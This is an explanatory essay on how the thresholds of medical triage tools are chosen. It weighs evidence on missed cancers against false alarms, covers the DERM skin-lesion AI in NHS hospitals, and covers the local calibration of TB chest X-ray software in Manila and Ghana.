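A missed cancer can lead to a lawsuit, while an unnecessary referral rarely does. A doctor who worries about being sued therefore has a reason to refer that is unrelated to the patient's health. Suppose the benefit to a patient of finding a cancer is nine times the harm of a false alarm, so that referral is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 10%. If the doctor gives as much weight to avoiding a lawsuit as to the patient's benefit, the benefit the doctor counts doubles and the threshold falls to about 5%. Patients with risks between 5% and 10% are then sent for tests that are, on balance, bad for them.

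There is less evidence than one might expect that clinicians' self-interest affects their referral decisions. Buckell and colleagues cite American focus groups in which clinicians wanted accurate cancer tests to avoid malpractice claims, while patients wanted accurate tests to avoid anxiety. This shows that clinicians think about lawsuits, but not how many more patients they refer as a result. The English GPs in the 2025 study did not seem to give their own interests much weight, but hypothetical patients can't sue, and few doctors would want to admit that they refer people to protect themselves. Kostopoulou and colleagues accept that self-interest might matter more in practice. They also note that GPs can face pressure to refer fewer patients, because hospitals complain about inappropriate referrals.

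Fear of litigation could also affect a tool's threshold unintentionally. If a developer set the threshold so that the tool referred as many patients as doctors did in the past, that number would include any extra referrals the doctors had made to protect themselves.

### How many false alarms would patients accept?

Patients will accept many false alarms, at least in surveys. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, a study of bowel cancer screening, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked 75 patients and 50 health professionals to choose between a standard CT scan of the bowel and an "enhanced" scan that would find one more cancer for every 5,000 people screened but raise more false alarms. Each false alarm meant an unnecessary colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The researchers varied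 the number of extra false alarms from one question to the next.

The median professional would accept 1,250 extra false alarms to find one extra cancer, and the median patient would accept 4,250, the largest number offered. These answers correspond to risk thresholds of about 0.08% and 0.02%. Among patients, 38% always chose the more sensitive scan, however many false alarms it produced, compared with 6% of professionals.

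It isn't clear that the people who gave these answers understood the implications. The researchers told participants that one in 500 colonoscopies perforates the bowel, so accepting 4,250 more colonoscopies to find one more cancer means accepting eight or nine perforated bowels. Participants who chose the most extreme option saw more slides stressing the harms, and about a third of those who had refused any trade-off on cancer then changed their minds.

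The rarity of cancer also inflates the figures. In the same study, professionals would let specificity fall by 25 points for cancer and 15 points for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, in return for the same 10-point gain in sensitivity. In numbers of people, they would accept only six extra false alarms to find one more polyp, which seems to imply that they thought missing a cancer was about 200 times as bad as missing a polyp. This gap is mostly due to the researchers' assumption that 25% of people have polyps and only 0.2% have cancer. Participants saw both the percentages and the numbers of people, and anyone who went by the percentages may not have meant to endorse a ratio in the thousands.

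A simpler approach is to ask people how likely cancer would have to be before they wanted a test. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care* (2016), Hollinghurst, Banks and colleagues asked 3,469 people aged 40 or over in the waiting rooms of 26 GP practices in England, between December 2011 and August 2012. Each person read a description of symptoms with a 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% chance of being cancer. At 1% risk, 87% wanted the test, and at 10% risk, 89% did. Risk made much difference only for colonoscopy, the most unpleasant of the tests, which 81% wanted at 1% risk and 89% at 10%.

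Most of these people would therefore want a test at a risk well below the 3% in England's guideline. Their true thresholds could be lower still, because the survey didn't include risks under 1%. But they may not have weighed benefits against harms as the threshold formula assumes. They were told that finding pancreatic cancer early does not necessarily improve survival, which should make the benefit of a test small. About nine in ten still wanted the test, perhaps because they wanted to know whether they had cancer.

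Hollinghurst and colleagues then asked those who wanted a test what they would pay for it, hoping to measure how strongly they wanted it. The average offer was £312 at 1% risk and £377 at 10%, so a tenfold increase in risk raised the offer by only about a fifth. Nearly one in five said they would pay nothing, some because they did not believe they should have to pay for health care. Hollinghurst and colleagues concluded that people seemed to have different motives when deciding whether they wanted a test and when deciding what they would pay for it.

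A more recent study gives a much lower ratio. Between September and December 2024, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, asked 1,018 UK adults to choose repeatedly between two screening programmes and no screening. The options differed in the numbers of cancers, deaths, false alarms, missed cancers and people treated for cancers that would never have harmed them. Judging by their choices, one missed cancer counted about as much as 11 false alarms, and one death from cancer about as much as 140 false alarms. These figures are rough because the published estimates are rounded.

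The ratio of 11 is low partly because deaths are counted separately. But even if every missed cancer led to a death that screening would have prevented, the ratio would be only about 150, far below the 4,250 that Boone's patients accepted. Both studies asked British people about cancer screening, so the method must account for much of the difference. The average also hides large differences among respondents. About two-thirds of Dennison's respondents strongly favoured screening and would probably have chosen it even if it prevented no cancers or deaths. Only about a quarter traded benefits against harms, as a cost ratio requires.

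Women asked about breast screening also tend to prefer false alarms to missed cancers. In a European survey covered by *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* (2019), over 60% would accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer. That is six or seven false alarms per cancer detected, though many might have accepted more. The Swedish women interviewed for *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (2024) agreed that hospitals should set the AI to be highly sensitive, after the interviewers explained that this would worry more women unnecessarily.

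### Do patients worry more about missed cases than doctors do?

Boone's study suggests that patients put more weight on missed cases than health professionals do, and the Swedish survey at least points the same way. Buckell and colleagues found the opposite when they asked 251 GPs and 1,005 members of the public in England to choose between hypothetical multi-cancer tests for people with symptoms. To accept a test that missed cancer in 40 of every 1,000 people it cleared instead of one, GPs wanted the share of positive results that are correct to rise by 32 percentage points, while the public wanted a rise of only 12.5 points. Buckell and colleagues conclude that GPs care much more than the public about avoiding missed cancers.

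This comparison is open to doubt because the GPs and the public saw different questions. The GPs saw both kinds of error in every question. Members of the public found that confusing in a pilot, so the researchers showed half of them only how often a positive result was wrong and the other half only how often a negative result was wrong. No member of the public traded one error against the other, and the researchers had to combine the two halves statistically. GPs also read that the risk of cancer after a negative test was 4%, while the public read that the test "rarely" got it wrong, followed by the number. The word "rarely" may well have made people worry less.

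The studies differ on whether patients or clinicians have the higher cost ratio, but in them nearly everyone thinks a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm. Only three of Kostopoulou's 200 GPs rated over-referral as the more serious error, and they may have misread the question. How much worse people consider a missed cancer depends heavily on how the question is asked. The GPs' seriousness ratings for the two errors predicted whom they would refer, but the number of false alarms they said they would accept did not. The upper limit of the scale also matters. The GPs could not choose a number above 100, while Boone's patients could go up to 4,250, and in both studies many people answered at or near the limit.

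### What a false alarm does to a patient

People may not know in advance how a false alarm will feel, so evidence from those who have had one is useful. Most of this evidence comes from breast screening. According to *Optimising data sharing whilst protecting participant privacy* (2025), about 54,000 women a year in England, or 3% of those screened, have a false-positive result.

*Quality of life following a false positive mammogram* (Gram, Lund and Slenker, 1990) reports interviews with 126 Norwegian women who had a false alarm and 152 whose mammogram was clear. Eighteen months after screening, 29% of the women with false alarms were anxious about breast cancer, compared with 13% of the others. Of the 30 women who had a biopsy, eight had pain in the breast and ten had reduced sexual sensitivity. Seven women called the false alarm the worst thing that had ever happened to them. Most, however,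 looked back on it as one of many minor stresses, and 98% would go for screening again.

If one in 20 false alarms is someone's worst experience, a GP who accepts 33 false alarms for each cancer found accepts that one or two people will go through this. At 4,250 false alarms per cancer, more than 200 people would. Referral for a suspicious mole may be less frightening than a recall after a mammogram, so these figures may not apply to a skin clinic.

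Studies differ on how long the distress lasts. The 2019 review of women's preferences describes two European studies in which women who had had a false alarm were still worse off psychologically three years later, and an American one in which the anxiety had gone within a year. Long waits for the all-clear may be one reason for the distress. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* (2015) reports that only 64% of women recalled because of a false alarm had been told within six months that they did not have cancer, and that the rest waited up to two years.

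A false alarm can also make a later missed case more likely if it discourages someone from going back. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) describes an analysis of more than 3.5 million American screenings, in which 77% of women returned for their next screening after a clear result, 61% after a false alarm that led to an early repeat scan, and 56% after two false alarms in a row. In other data the fall was about 3%, but the women who stayed away had about three times the odds of a cancer appearing between screenings. The simple threshold formula leaves this out unless someone adds it to the harm of a false alarm.

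Experience seems to change how people weigh the errors. In *Defining the information needs of lung cancer screening participants* (2019), people who had been through a false alarm spoke of a "terrible fright", while others imagined that further tests would make them feel looked after. In the study by Buckell and colleagues, people with more knowledge and experience of cancer were much more put off by a test whose positive results were often wrong. In Boone's study, the patients who refused to trade were older, poorer and less educated than those who traded. A hospital that surveyed its patients to find a cost ratio would therefore get a different answer depending on who responded.

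Doctors can't easily guess what patients prefer. *A Review of Studies Examining Stated Preferences for Cancer Screening* (2006) reports early results from a bowel cancer study in which doctors often predicted that patients would prefer no screening when the patients wanted it. A doctor choosing a threshold for patients could easily set it higher than they would. Whether patients' preferences should determine the threshold is an ethical question that surveys can't settle.

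## What happens when the manufacturer sets the threshold?

Patients at the Bradford skin clinic have no say in the threshold that decides whether they see a dermatologist, because Skin Analytics sets it before a hospital starts using its tool, DERM. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that 25 NHS trusts, which run English hospitals, already use DERM. By the company's count, the tool has checked over 250,000 people and detected over 25,000 cancers.

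The two errors affect a manufacturer differently from a patient or a hospital. A missed melanoma could damage Skin Analytics' reputation and put its certification at risk. A false alarm does the company almost no direct harm, but hospitals buy DERM to save appointments, and few would pay for a tool that referred nearly everyone. The threshold that balances these pressures would match the one a patient would choose only by coincidence.

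### How DERM decides who can go home

DERM analyses only the magnified photograph of a lesion (a mole or other mark), without the patient's history. It labels the lesion as one of the three common skin cancers, one of two kinds of pre-cancer, an atypical mole, or benign (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023, *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*).

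DERM labels each lesion with the most serious diagnosis whose threshold the image crosses, even if another diagnosis is more likely. A lesion that is probably a harmless growth therefore gets the label "melanoma" if it looks enough like a melanoma. A patient can go home only if DERM labels all her lesions benign.

Hospitals have some influence, because they agree with the company what should happen after each label. According to Skin Analytics' *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022), most but not all hospitals send patients with actinic keratosis, a common pre-cancer, to a dermatologist. But the company decides how suspicious a lesion must look to get a label.

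### A target for cancers but not for false alarms

Skin Analytics set DERM's thresholds so that the tool would find at least 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas, and at least 90% of basal cell carcinomas and pre-cancers. The company says it bases its targets on the best clinical performance in the published literature, and that its Clinical Advisory Committee agreed them. It describes the committee as dermatologists and health economists, and doesn't mention patients.

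The lower target for basal cell carcinoma suggests that the company considers missing one less serious, which is reasonable for a slow-growing cancer. But neither target shows how many false alarms the company would accept to find one more cancer.

The DERM-005 trial, reported by Marsden, Kemos and colleagues in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2024), gives a rough idea. It compared DERM with dermatologists who read photographs remotely at a London hospital, and covered 789 lesions, 67 of them cancers. The researchers ran the same version of DERM at two settings, one chosen for the study and the one the NHS was using.

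| | Cancers found (of 67) | False alarms (of 722) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM, study setting | 61 | 121 | 91.0% | 83.2% |
| DERM, NHS setting | 63 | 193 | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| Dermatologists | 65 | 203 | 97.0% | 71.9% |

The NHS setting finds two more cancers than the study setting and raises 72 more false alarms, or 36 for each extra cancer. So the NHS setting is the better choice only for someone with a cost ratio above 36. This figure is very uncertain because it depends on two cancers, and the paper's breakdown by cancer type accounts for only one of them, a melanoma.

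The trial also shows a problem with using dermatologists' performance as the target. The researchers chose the study setting to match a sensitivity of 91.46%, their estimate for dermatologists from earlier research, but the dermatologists in the trial found 97% of the cancers. A hospital with skilled dermatologists could therefore buy a tool that meets its target and still miss more cancers than before. However, the 97% figure may be too high. At the NHS setting, DERM labelled as cancer 35 lesions that the dermatologists had discharged, and nobody followed these up.

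Marsden and colleagues conclude that DERM cleared significantly more lesions that didn't need urgent referral than the dermatologists did. This is true at the threshold used in the study, where DERM cleared 83% of these lesions and the dermatologists cleared 72%. At the threshold used in the NHS, DERM cleared 73%, which is hardly better than the dermatologists. The paper's estimated savings of about £156,000 and 259 specialist hours per 1,000 patients are also based on the study threshold.

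Some clinicians told evaluators that DERM might label too many low-risk lesions as high risk, leading to extra biopsies, while others said it had reduced biopsies. In the trial, biopsying every lesion that DERM labelled as cancer would have meant about three biopsies per cancer at the study setting and 4.1 at the NHS setting, compared with 4.2 from the dermatologists' own decisions.

DERM-003, a trial that compared the tool with dermatologists who saw patients in person, makes the fear look more reasonable. NICE reports that sensitivity was 96.0% for DERM and 93.8% for the dermatologists, but specificity was 45.0% for DERM and 77.4% for the dermatologists. Among 1,000 urgent referrals, 60 of them cancers, DERM would find about one more cancer than the dermatologists and raise about 300 more false alarms. The difference in sensitivity could be due to chance. Whether a false alarm leads to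 a biopsy depends on the dermatologist who sees the patient next.

### Fewer false alarms from a new version

When a tool improves, its manufacturer can use the improvement to find more cancers, raise fewer false alarms, or do some of each. A fixed sensitivity target favours fewer false alarms, because the company has already decided what share of cancers the tool needs to find.

In April 2022 Skin Analytics replaced version A of DERM with version B at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk. The company was confident that version B would meet the same sensitivity targets and clear more benign lesions. Thomas and colleagues found that the share of benign lesions cleared rose from 49.4% to 73.4% in Birmingham and from 40.7% to 70.1% in West Suffolk. The share of cancers that DERM labelled as cancer also rose, from 96.0% to 98.9% in Birmingham and from 99.3% to 100% in West Suffolk.

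Version B did worse on lesions that were not cancer but still needed attention, such as pre-cancers and atypical moles. Of all the lesions that should have led to a referral, version A labelled 6.6% benign in Birmingham and 5.1% in West Suffolk. With version B, these figures roughly doubled, to 12.6% and 10.5%. None of the lesions that version B wrongly labelled benign was a cancer, so whether it missed more cases depends on what counts as a case. Simmonds, Walton and Llewellyn (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, a review for NICE, pooled several studies and found a similar gap between DERM's sensitivity for cancers alone (96.1%) and for all lesions that aren't benign (86.2%).

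In a commentary on the study by Thomas and colleagues, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) doubt that its figures are reliable. After the software update, the share of patients with a recorded skin cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. An update shouldn't change how many patients have cancer. They suspect that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result, so the study may have missed their cancers. They also object that DERM assessed only 75% of the 14,500 patients, with no breakdown of why the others were left out, and that the specificity figures exclude atypical moles, which are among the hardest to tell from melanoma. They conclude that the study does not support using the AI alone.

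Skin Analytics has since published much more data. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, covers 150,854 patients seen between December 2023 and November 2025. Everyone who wrote it works for the company. Of the lesions that DERM assessed, 22.5% still have no confirmed outcome. Among the rest, DERM found 96.9% of melanomas, 98.1% of squamous cell carcinomas and 97.9% of basal cell carcinomas. It missed about 59 of 1,889 melanomas, though a dermatologist also checked every lesion in the analysis.

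DERM exceeds its target for basal cell carcinoma by eight points. The company could raise its threshold for that cancer, refer fewer people and still meet the target, so the targets alone don't explain its choice of threshold.

Of the lesions that DERM cleared, 0.5% (one in 200) were cancers. By the rule in the section on net benefit, anyone who thinks a missed cancer is less than 199 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer using DERM to referring everyone. Many patients in Boone's study of bowel screening gave much higher ratios, though for a different cancer and a different test.

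DERM seems better at preventing unnecessary appointments than unnecessary biopsies. It cleared 87.1% of the benign lesions dermatologists had diagnosed by eye, but only 23.7% of those they had found suspicious enough to biopsy. Cancers may also be harder to find among suspicious lesions. HealthDay's *AI-Based Medical Device Has High Accuracy for Skin Cancer* describes a study of a version called DERM+ in patients doctors had already selected for biopsy. DERM+ found 93.7% of 126 melanomas, slightly below the 95% target, although a shortfall that small could be due to chance.

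### Why did dermatologists overrule so many discharges?

In Birmingham and West Suffolk, dermatologists working with Skin Analytics checked every discharge that DERM proposed. They overturned between 36% and 49% of these proposals, depending on the hospital and the version of DERM, and sent 1,317 of 3,344 patients to the hospitals' own dermatologists.

A second reader may overturn a discharge because her referral threshold is lower than DERM's, or because she has information that makes the risk look higher. The readers had the patient's medical history and ordinary photographs as well as the magnified image, so both explanations are possible.

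If the readers overturned DERM's decisions mainly because they had better information, we would expect cancers among the overturned cases. With version A there were 12 among 583 patients, so the readers did catch cancers in people DERM would have sent home. They referred about 48 people without cancer for each cancer they found, which is worthwhile for anyone with a cost ratio above 48. With version B there were no cancers among 734 patients, which looks more like the readers were using a lower threshold. But a sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of one in 250, and if Anderson and colleagues are right about the missing results, some cancers may not have been counted.

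The readers may also have been looking for conditions other than cancer. NICE's clinical experts pointed out that DERM recognises only six types of benign lesion and two of pre-cancer, while a dermatologist can identify other conditions that need treatment. The hospital dermatologists, who sometimes had better photographs, discharged about 39% of the patients whose cases had been overturned in Birmingham, and 11% (version A) and 26% (version B) in West Suffolk. They apparently thought most of the others needed some care, even if few had cancer.

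The second readers also lost little by being cautious. When they overturned a discharge, they avoided responsibility for a possible missed cancer, and the hospital had to find time for the patient.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by showing dermatologists only the magnified image and asking them to estimate the risk and decide whether to refer. A dermatologist who puts the risk at 0.5% and still refers the patient has a low threshold, while one who puts it at 10% disagrees with DERM about the lesion itself. Thomas and colleagues report no such estimates, so we can't infer the readers' cost ratio from the overturned discharges.

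However, one can estimate what second reads cost. NICE's external reviewers thought second reads might raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, which would find 18 more cancers among 10,000 urgent referrals with 600 cancers. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that second reads for that many referrals take about 900 hospital dermatologist appointments and £60,000. Each extra cancer would therefore take about 50 appointments and £3,300 to find. The true figures are probably higher, because DERM can't assess about a quarter of lesions and its measured sensitivity is now above 95%, which leaves fewer cancers for a second reader to catch.

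An evaluation summarised by NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research partnership, found that dropping the second read slightly lowered costs and slightly improved health at every site. However, the data were inconsistent, which left the study broadly inconclusive.

Many people want a doctor involved anyway. The lay members of NICE's committee preferred a dermatologist to examine suspicious lesions in person, because they thought the assessment would be more thorough. This doesn't mean they had a higher cost ratio, since a dermatologist who sees the patient can also check the rest of her skin. But clinical experts told the committee that staff shortages made such full-body checks impractical.

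The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes a survey in which more than 2,300 UK patients, GPs and members of the public chose between hypothetical AI tools. Avoiding missed cancers mattered most to every group, and more to GPs than to the others. Respondents also preferred tools that a health professional uses in a GP surgery to tools that patients use alone at home.

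### Darker skin

The same threshold can produce different operating points in different patient groups. Thomas and colleagues had confirmed diagnoses for 94 lesions on the two darkest of six standard skin types. DERM cleared 39 of the 88 benign ones, or 44%. Version B assessed about two-thirds of the 94 lesions and cleared more than 70% of benign lesions overall, so one would expect around 65%. DERM may therefore raise more false alarms on dark skin, though the sample is small and may have included a different mix of lesions.

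Only one of the 94 lesions was a cancer. DERM referred it, but one cancer can't show whether the tool misses more cancers on dark skin. NICE's reviewers noted that more recent company data showed no missed cancers in these patients, and the committee replied that the amount of data was still small. DERM also can't assess palms, soles or skin under the nails, where people with dark skin are most likely to develop melanoma, so lesions in those places go straight to a dermatologist.

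NICE therefore recommends that a health professional review DERM's results for patients with black or brown skin. Skin Analytics says its platform can automatically send patients with the two darkest skin types to a clinician if DERM would otherwise discharge them, and that this affects 2% to 4% of patients. In effect, these patients get a lower threshold than everyone else. Fewer of them should go home with an undetected cancer, but more will have unnecessary appointments, and this group may already have more false alarms.

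### How the NHS came to accept DERM

NICE's draft *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (August 2024) called for more research before the NHS used DERM. Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, and NHS England both objected, and NICE's *Diagnostics Consultation Document* records their arguments. NHS England said that referrals already matched or exceeded what specialists could handle, and that only automated AI could really reduce the burden. Skin Analytics said that a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas were on non-urgent waiting lists. If so, some of the people who wait longer because of false alarms have cancer.

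A resolution panel then decided that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (May 2025) recommended using DERM for three years while researchers gather more evidence.

NICE's committee did not propose a different threshold. It came closest to a cost ratio when it agreed that sensitivity for cancers is "as important as" sensitivity for non-cancer lesions. The committee probably meant only that both figures matter, but taken literally, the statement matches the Youden index's weighting, which on this pathway treats one missed cancer as being as bad as about 16 false alarms.

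NHS England's response to NICE, *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and says they can let DERM discharge patients by itself "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". NHS England repeated this advice in a December 2025 toolkit. According to Skin Analytics, local confidence means staff take good photographs and know which lesions to exclude. A hospital can have that confidence without considering whether the threshold reflects its own costs or its patients' preferences.

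The NHS is now expanding this use of DERM. Stanciuc reports that all 18 trusts in South East England, a region of about nine million people, will use the tool from autumn 2026. The three-year programme lets them discharge patients whom no dermatologist has seen. Skin Analytics expects the trusts to discharge up to a third of urgent referrals early and save about 27,000 appointments a year, though the same press release also gives a figure of up to 40%.

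Independent evidence will take longer. Southampton Clinical Trials Unit's *REAL-DERM* describes a study commissioned by NHS England and still in set-up in 2026. It will use the records of at least 200,000 adults to compare DERM alone, DERM followed by remote review of the patients it doesn't discharge, remote specialist review without DERM, and direct referral to a specialist. Skin Analytics will not lead the study or interpret its results. The study should show whether DERM is as safe as usual care at the company's threshold, but the published plan doesn't include testing a different one.

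## What happens when a public health programme sets the threshold?

Tuberculosis (TB) kills more people than any other single infection, although drugs can usually cure it. Many people with TB feel well, so health programmes look for it by X-raying chests in clinics, prisons and markets. The countries with the most TB often have too few radiologists to read the images. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) began recommending software as an alternative to a human reader for X-rays of people aged 15 or over.

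The software gives each X-ray a score, from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1, for how strongly it suggests TB. People who score above the threshold cough up a sputum sample, which a laboratory checks with a molecular test, usually Xpert. After a false alarm, the programme pays for an unnecessary test and the patient has a worrying wait. A missed case can leave TB untreated, and Phillips, Galvan and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, note that untreated TB kills nearly half of those who have it and goes on spreading. A public programme therefore has a reason to count harms to people it never screened, but it also has to pay for every test.

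### Why WHO wants a local threshold

In its screening guideline, WHO leaves the threshold to the user, partly because the same score means different things in different products. The review *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a South African comparison of 12 products. At a threshold of 0.5, the least sensitive product found fewer than half of the TB cases and the most sensitive found 89%.

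The number of false alarms for each case found also depends on how common TB is among the people tested. WHO expects fewer than 5% of people to have TB when a programme screens the general public, but 10% to 20% when a clinic tests patients with symptoms. Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 45% specificity in both settings, close to the figures that *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis* (2026) gives for one product in South African communities. It would raise about 60 false alarms for each case found where 1% of people have TB, and between five and six where 10% do.

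WHO calls choosing a local threshold "calibration", a word that can also mean checking a tool's probabilities. WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (2021) sets out the method. A programme X-rays a sample of the people it plans to screen and tests everyone's sputum, whatever their CAD score. It can then work out how many cases each threshold would miss and how many tests each would require. If 2% of people have TB and the programme expects 70% sensitivity, it needs about 16,000 participants.

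WHO's online calculator has users enter the price of a confirmatory test but not the cost of a missed case. In a fictional prison example, screening at a threshold of 10 misses only 14 cases but costs about $1.8 million in testing. Raising the threshold to 99 cuts testing costs to about $63,000 but misses 93% of cases. WHO tells the team to decide what is acceptable, and warns that the costs of missed diagnoses are "less concrete" than those of unnecessary tests. A programme with a tight budget could easily give more weight to the cost of testing.

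Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, say that WHO also advises programmes to set a sensitivity target suited to their setting. They describe choosing the threshold as both a technical decision and one about local priorities and capacity. But such a target, like a manufacturer's, doesn't specify how many tests are worth doing to find one more case.

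### Four ways to choose, and who can change the setting

Few programmes can afford WHO's full study. Stop TB Partnership's *Introduction to Threshold Selection*, an undated training course, describes it alongside three cheaper strategies:

- **Set and forget.** The programme takes a threshold from the manufacturer, a published study or its own past experience, and keeps it.
- **Reactive adjustment.** The programme starts the same way, but moves the threshold a little when something goes wrong, such as too many missed cases or too few positive tests.
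- **Iterative calibration.** The programme picks a target, such as a sensitivity or a share of tests that should be positive, and analyses its data in rounds until it reaches the target.
- **A full calibration study.** The programme tests a sample of people at every score, as WHO recommends.

Stop TB Partnership points out that "set and forget" assumes the software will perform as well locally as it did elsewhere, which is unlikely. Even a local threshold may come from the manufacturer. For programmes that buy through one international purchasing scheme, Delft Imaging, which makes the tool CAD4TB, analyses up to 200 local X-rays and recommends a threshold.

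The course also says that only the manufacturer can change the threshold, in a part of the software that users can't reach. This seems out of date, at least for CAD4TB. A 2026 document from the Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand describes version 7 as having a "user-defined threshold". In any case, CAD4TB shows staff the score, so they can compare it with any cut-off they like.

But the manufacturer still controls what the score means. Chen and colleagues describe an update to Lunit INSIGHT, another X-ray tool, that raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61. At the old threshold, specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. A programme that installed the update without choosing a new threshold would have sent many more healthy people for tests.

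### Missed cases that nobody tested for

In *Performance of chest X-ray with computer-aided detection*, Marquez, Carpio and colleagues (2025) studied TB screening in the Philippines with the qXR tool. According to Chen and colleagues, raising the tool's threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the estimated share of molecular tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9%, and the estimated share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%.

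Whether this is a good trade depends on how common TB is. If one in 20 people would test positive, the higher threshold saves 170 more tests per 1,000 people and misses about three more cases, so it avoids roughly 60 false alarms for each extra missed case. If one in ten would test positive, it avoids about 30 for each extra missed case.

Chen and colleagues call the Philippine figures "pseudo-estimates" because most people below the threshold never had a sputum test. Nobody knows how many of them had TB, so the true share of missed cases could be higher.

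In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) analysed 52,835 people in Uganda whom a programme had screened with qXR. About 83% scored below 0.1, and the programme didn't ask them for sputum. The share of all TB cases that a threshold of 0.5 would find depends on how many people in this low-scoring group had TB. It would find 79% if one in 1,000 did, but only 66% if three in 1,000 did.

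A programme can get a better estimate by testing a random sample of people below the threshold and scaling up the result. It is hard to justify this to a busy laboratory, because the people tested probably don't have TB. The estimate would still be too low if the test missed cases. Chen and colleagues also review a study of people living with TB patients, in which routine Xpert on one sputum sample found only seven of 23 cases.

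### How a project in Manila arrived at 32

Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, describe a simpler approach than WHO's. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, was screening people from a truck in Tondo, a poor and crowded district of Manila, when it introduced CAD4TB in October 2022.

The team chose its first threshold by matching its radiologists' referral rate. The radiologists had sent 35% of 641 people for an Xpert test, and a software threshold of about 27 would have referred the same share on the same X-rays. The team hoped that staff and patients would accept the software more easily if the number of referrals stayed the same. It started slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases. Matching the referral rate also copies whatever weights the radiologists gave to the two errors, without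 anyone having to state them.

The laboratory could take about 30 of these referrals a day, or 35% of the people screened on a busy day. In the first two weeks the software referred 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28. That kept referrals within the limit for almost eight months.

In July 2023 the team raised the threshold again, to 32, although the laboratory was keeping up with testing. Only 1.5% of tests had been positive among people scoring 28 to 31, compared with 3.5% among those scoring 32 to 35. The next table uses the paper's counts to show how many positive results the programme would have missed at this threshold and at higher ones.

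| Change in threshold | Tests avoided | Extra missed cases | False alarms avoided per extra missed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 to 32 | 402 | 7 | 56 |
| 32 to 34 | 150 | 5 | 29 |
| 32 to 60 | 1,177 | 81 | about 14 |

Someone who prefers a threshold of 32 to both 28 and 34 is treating one missed case as equal to between 29 and 56 false alarms. The paper doesn't state a cost ratio, and this estimate is rough because it depends on only 12 cases. It also leaves out any cases among people who scored below 28 and never had a test.

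The last row shows why the team rejected 60, which the paper gives as the manufacturer's recommendation. Compared with 28, it would have missed 88 of 340 cases, or 26%. (The paper's discussion says 15.5%, but its own counts support the higher figure.)

After the threshold changed to 32, the share of screened people found to have TB fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. Losing seven cases in 340 would have lowered it by only about 0.1 percentage points, so most of the fall was probably due to differences in who came for screening. The project didn't run the two thresholds side by side, so this explanation is uncertain.

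Carnimeo and colleagues also interviewed ten health workers and five people from MSF and the national TB programme. A Manila health official said the laboratory's machine had only four modules and served 44 health centres. An MSF worker said the programme loses patients when results are slow, because some people are in Tondo only to work at the port and soon move on. Several people talked about finding a "sweet spot". One wanted to be able to test people who scored below the threshold when their X-ray looked suspicious, but then added, "Yeah, but it uses resources, so maybe not."

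Staff were reluctant to make the screening less sensitive until they saw how few tests were positive just above the old threshold. Some also argued that missing a few people was tolerable because their symptoms would persist and they would come back. That argument doesn't work for people without symptoms, who made up 26% of the TB cases found in a 2016 national survey of the Philippines, according to Carnimeo and colleagues.

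### Putting a missed case and a test on one scale

A cost-effectiveness model gives the exchange rate that the Manila team did not state. Adusi-Poku, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis of computer aided detection for tuberculosis in Ghana*, compared three CAD4TB thresholds using data from 701 outpatients with symptoms.

The model measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health. A year in which illness reduces someone's health to 0.8 on a scale from 0 (equivalent to death) to 1 (full health) counts as 0.8 QALYs, so the person loses 0.2.

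For each patient, the researchers multiplied the loss of health by the length of the illness so far. If the patient had TB and scored below the threshold, they multiplied the result by five, to allow for longer suffering and a higher risk of death. They then valued each QALY at $1,103, half of Ghana's annual economic output per person, and each Xpert test at $43.90. Once both kinds of error are expressed in dollars, one can add them up and find the threshold with the lowest total.

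The table compares each threshold with existing care, in which staff ask about symptoms and a person reads the X-ray.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Change in cost | Change in QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 91.5% | 61% | −$8,605 | +11.16 |
| 56 | 90.4% | 67% | −$9,790 | +10.08 |
| 68 | 85.1% | 74% | −$11,590 | −9.37 |

The paper gives 51 as the manufacturer's recommended threshold, but the Manila paper gives 60 for the same software version. The threshold of 68 comes from the Youden index. Because almost half of these patients had TB, the index gives a missed case about the same weight as an unnecessary test. This weighting can harm patients, as the loss of 9.37 QALYs shows.

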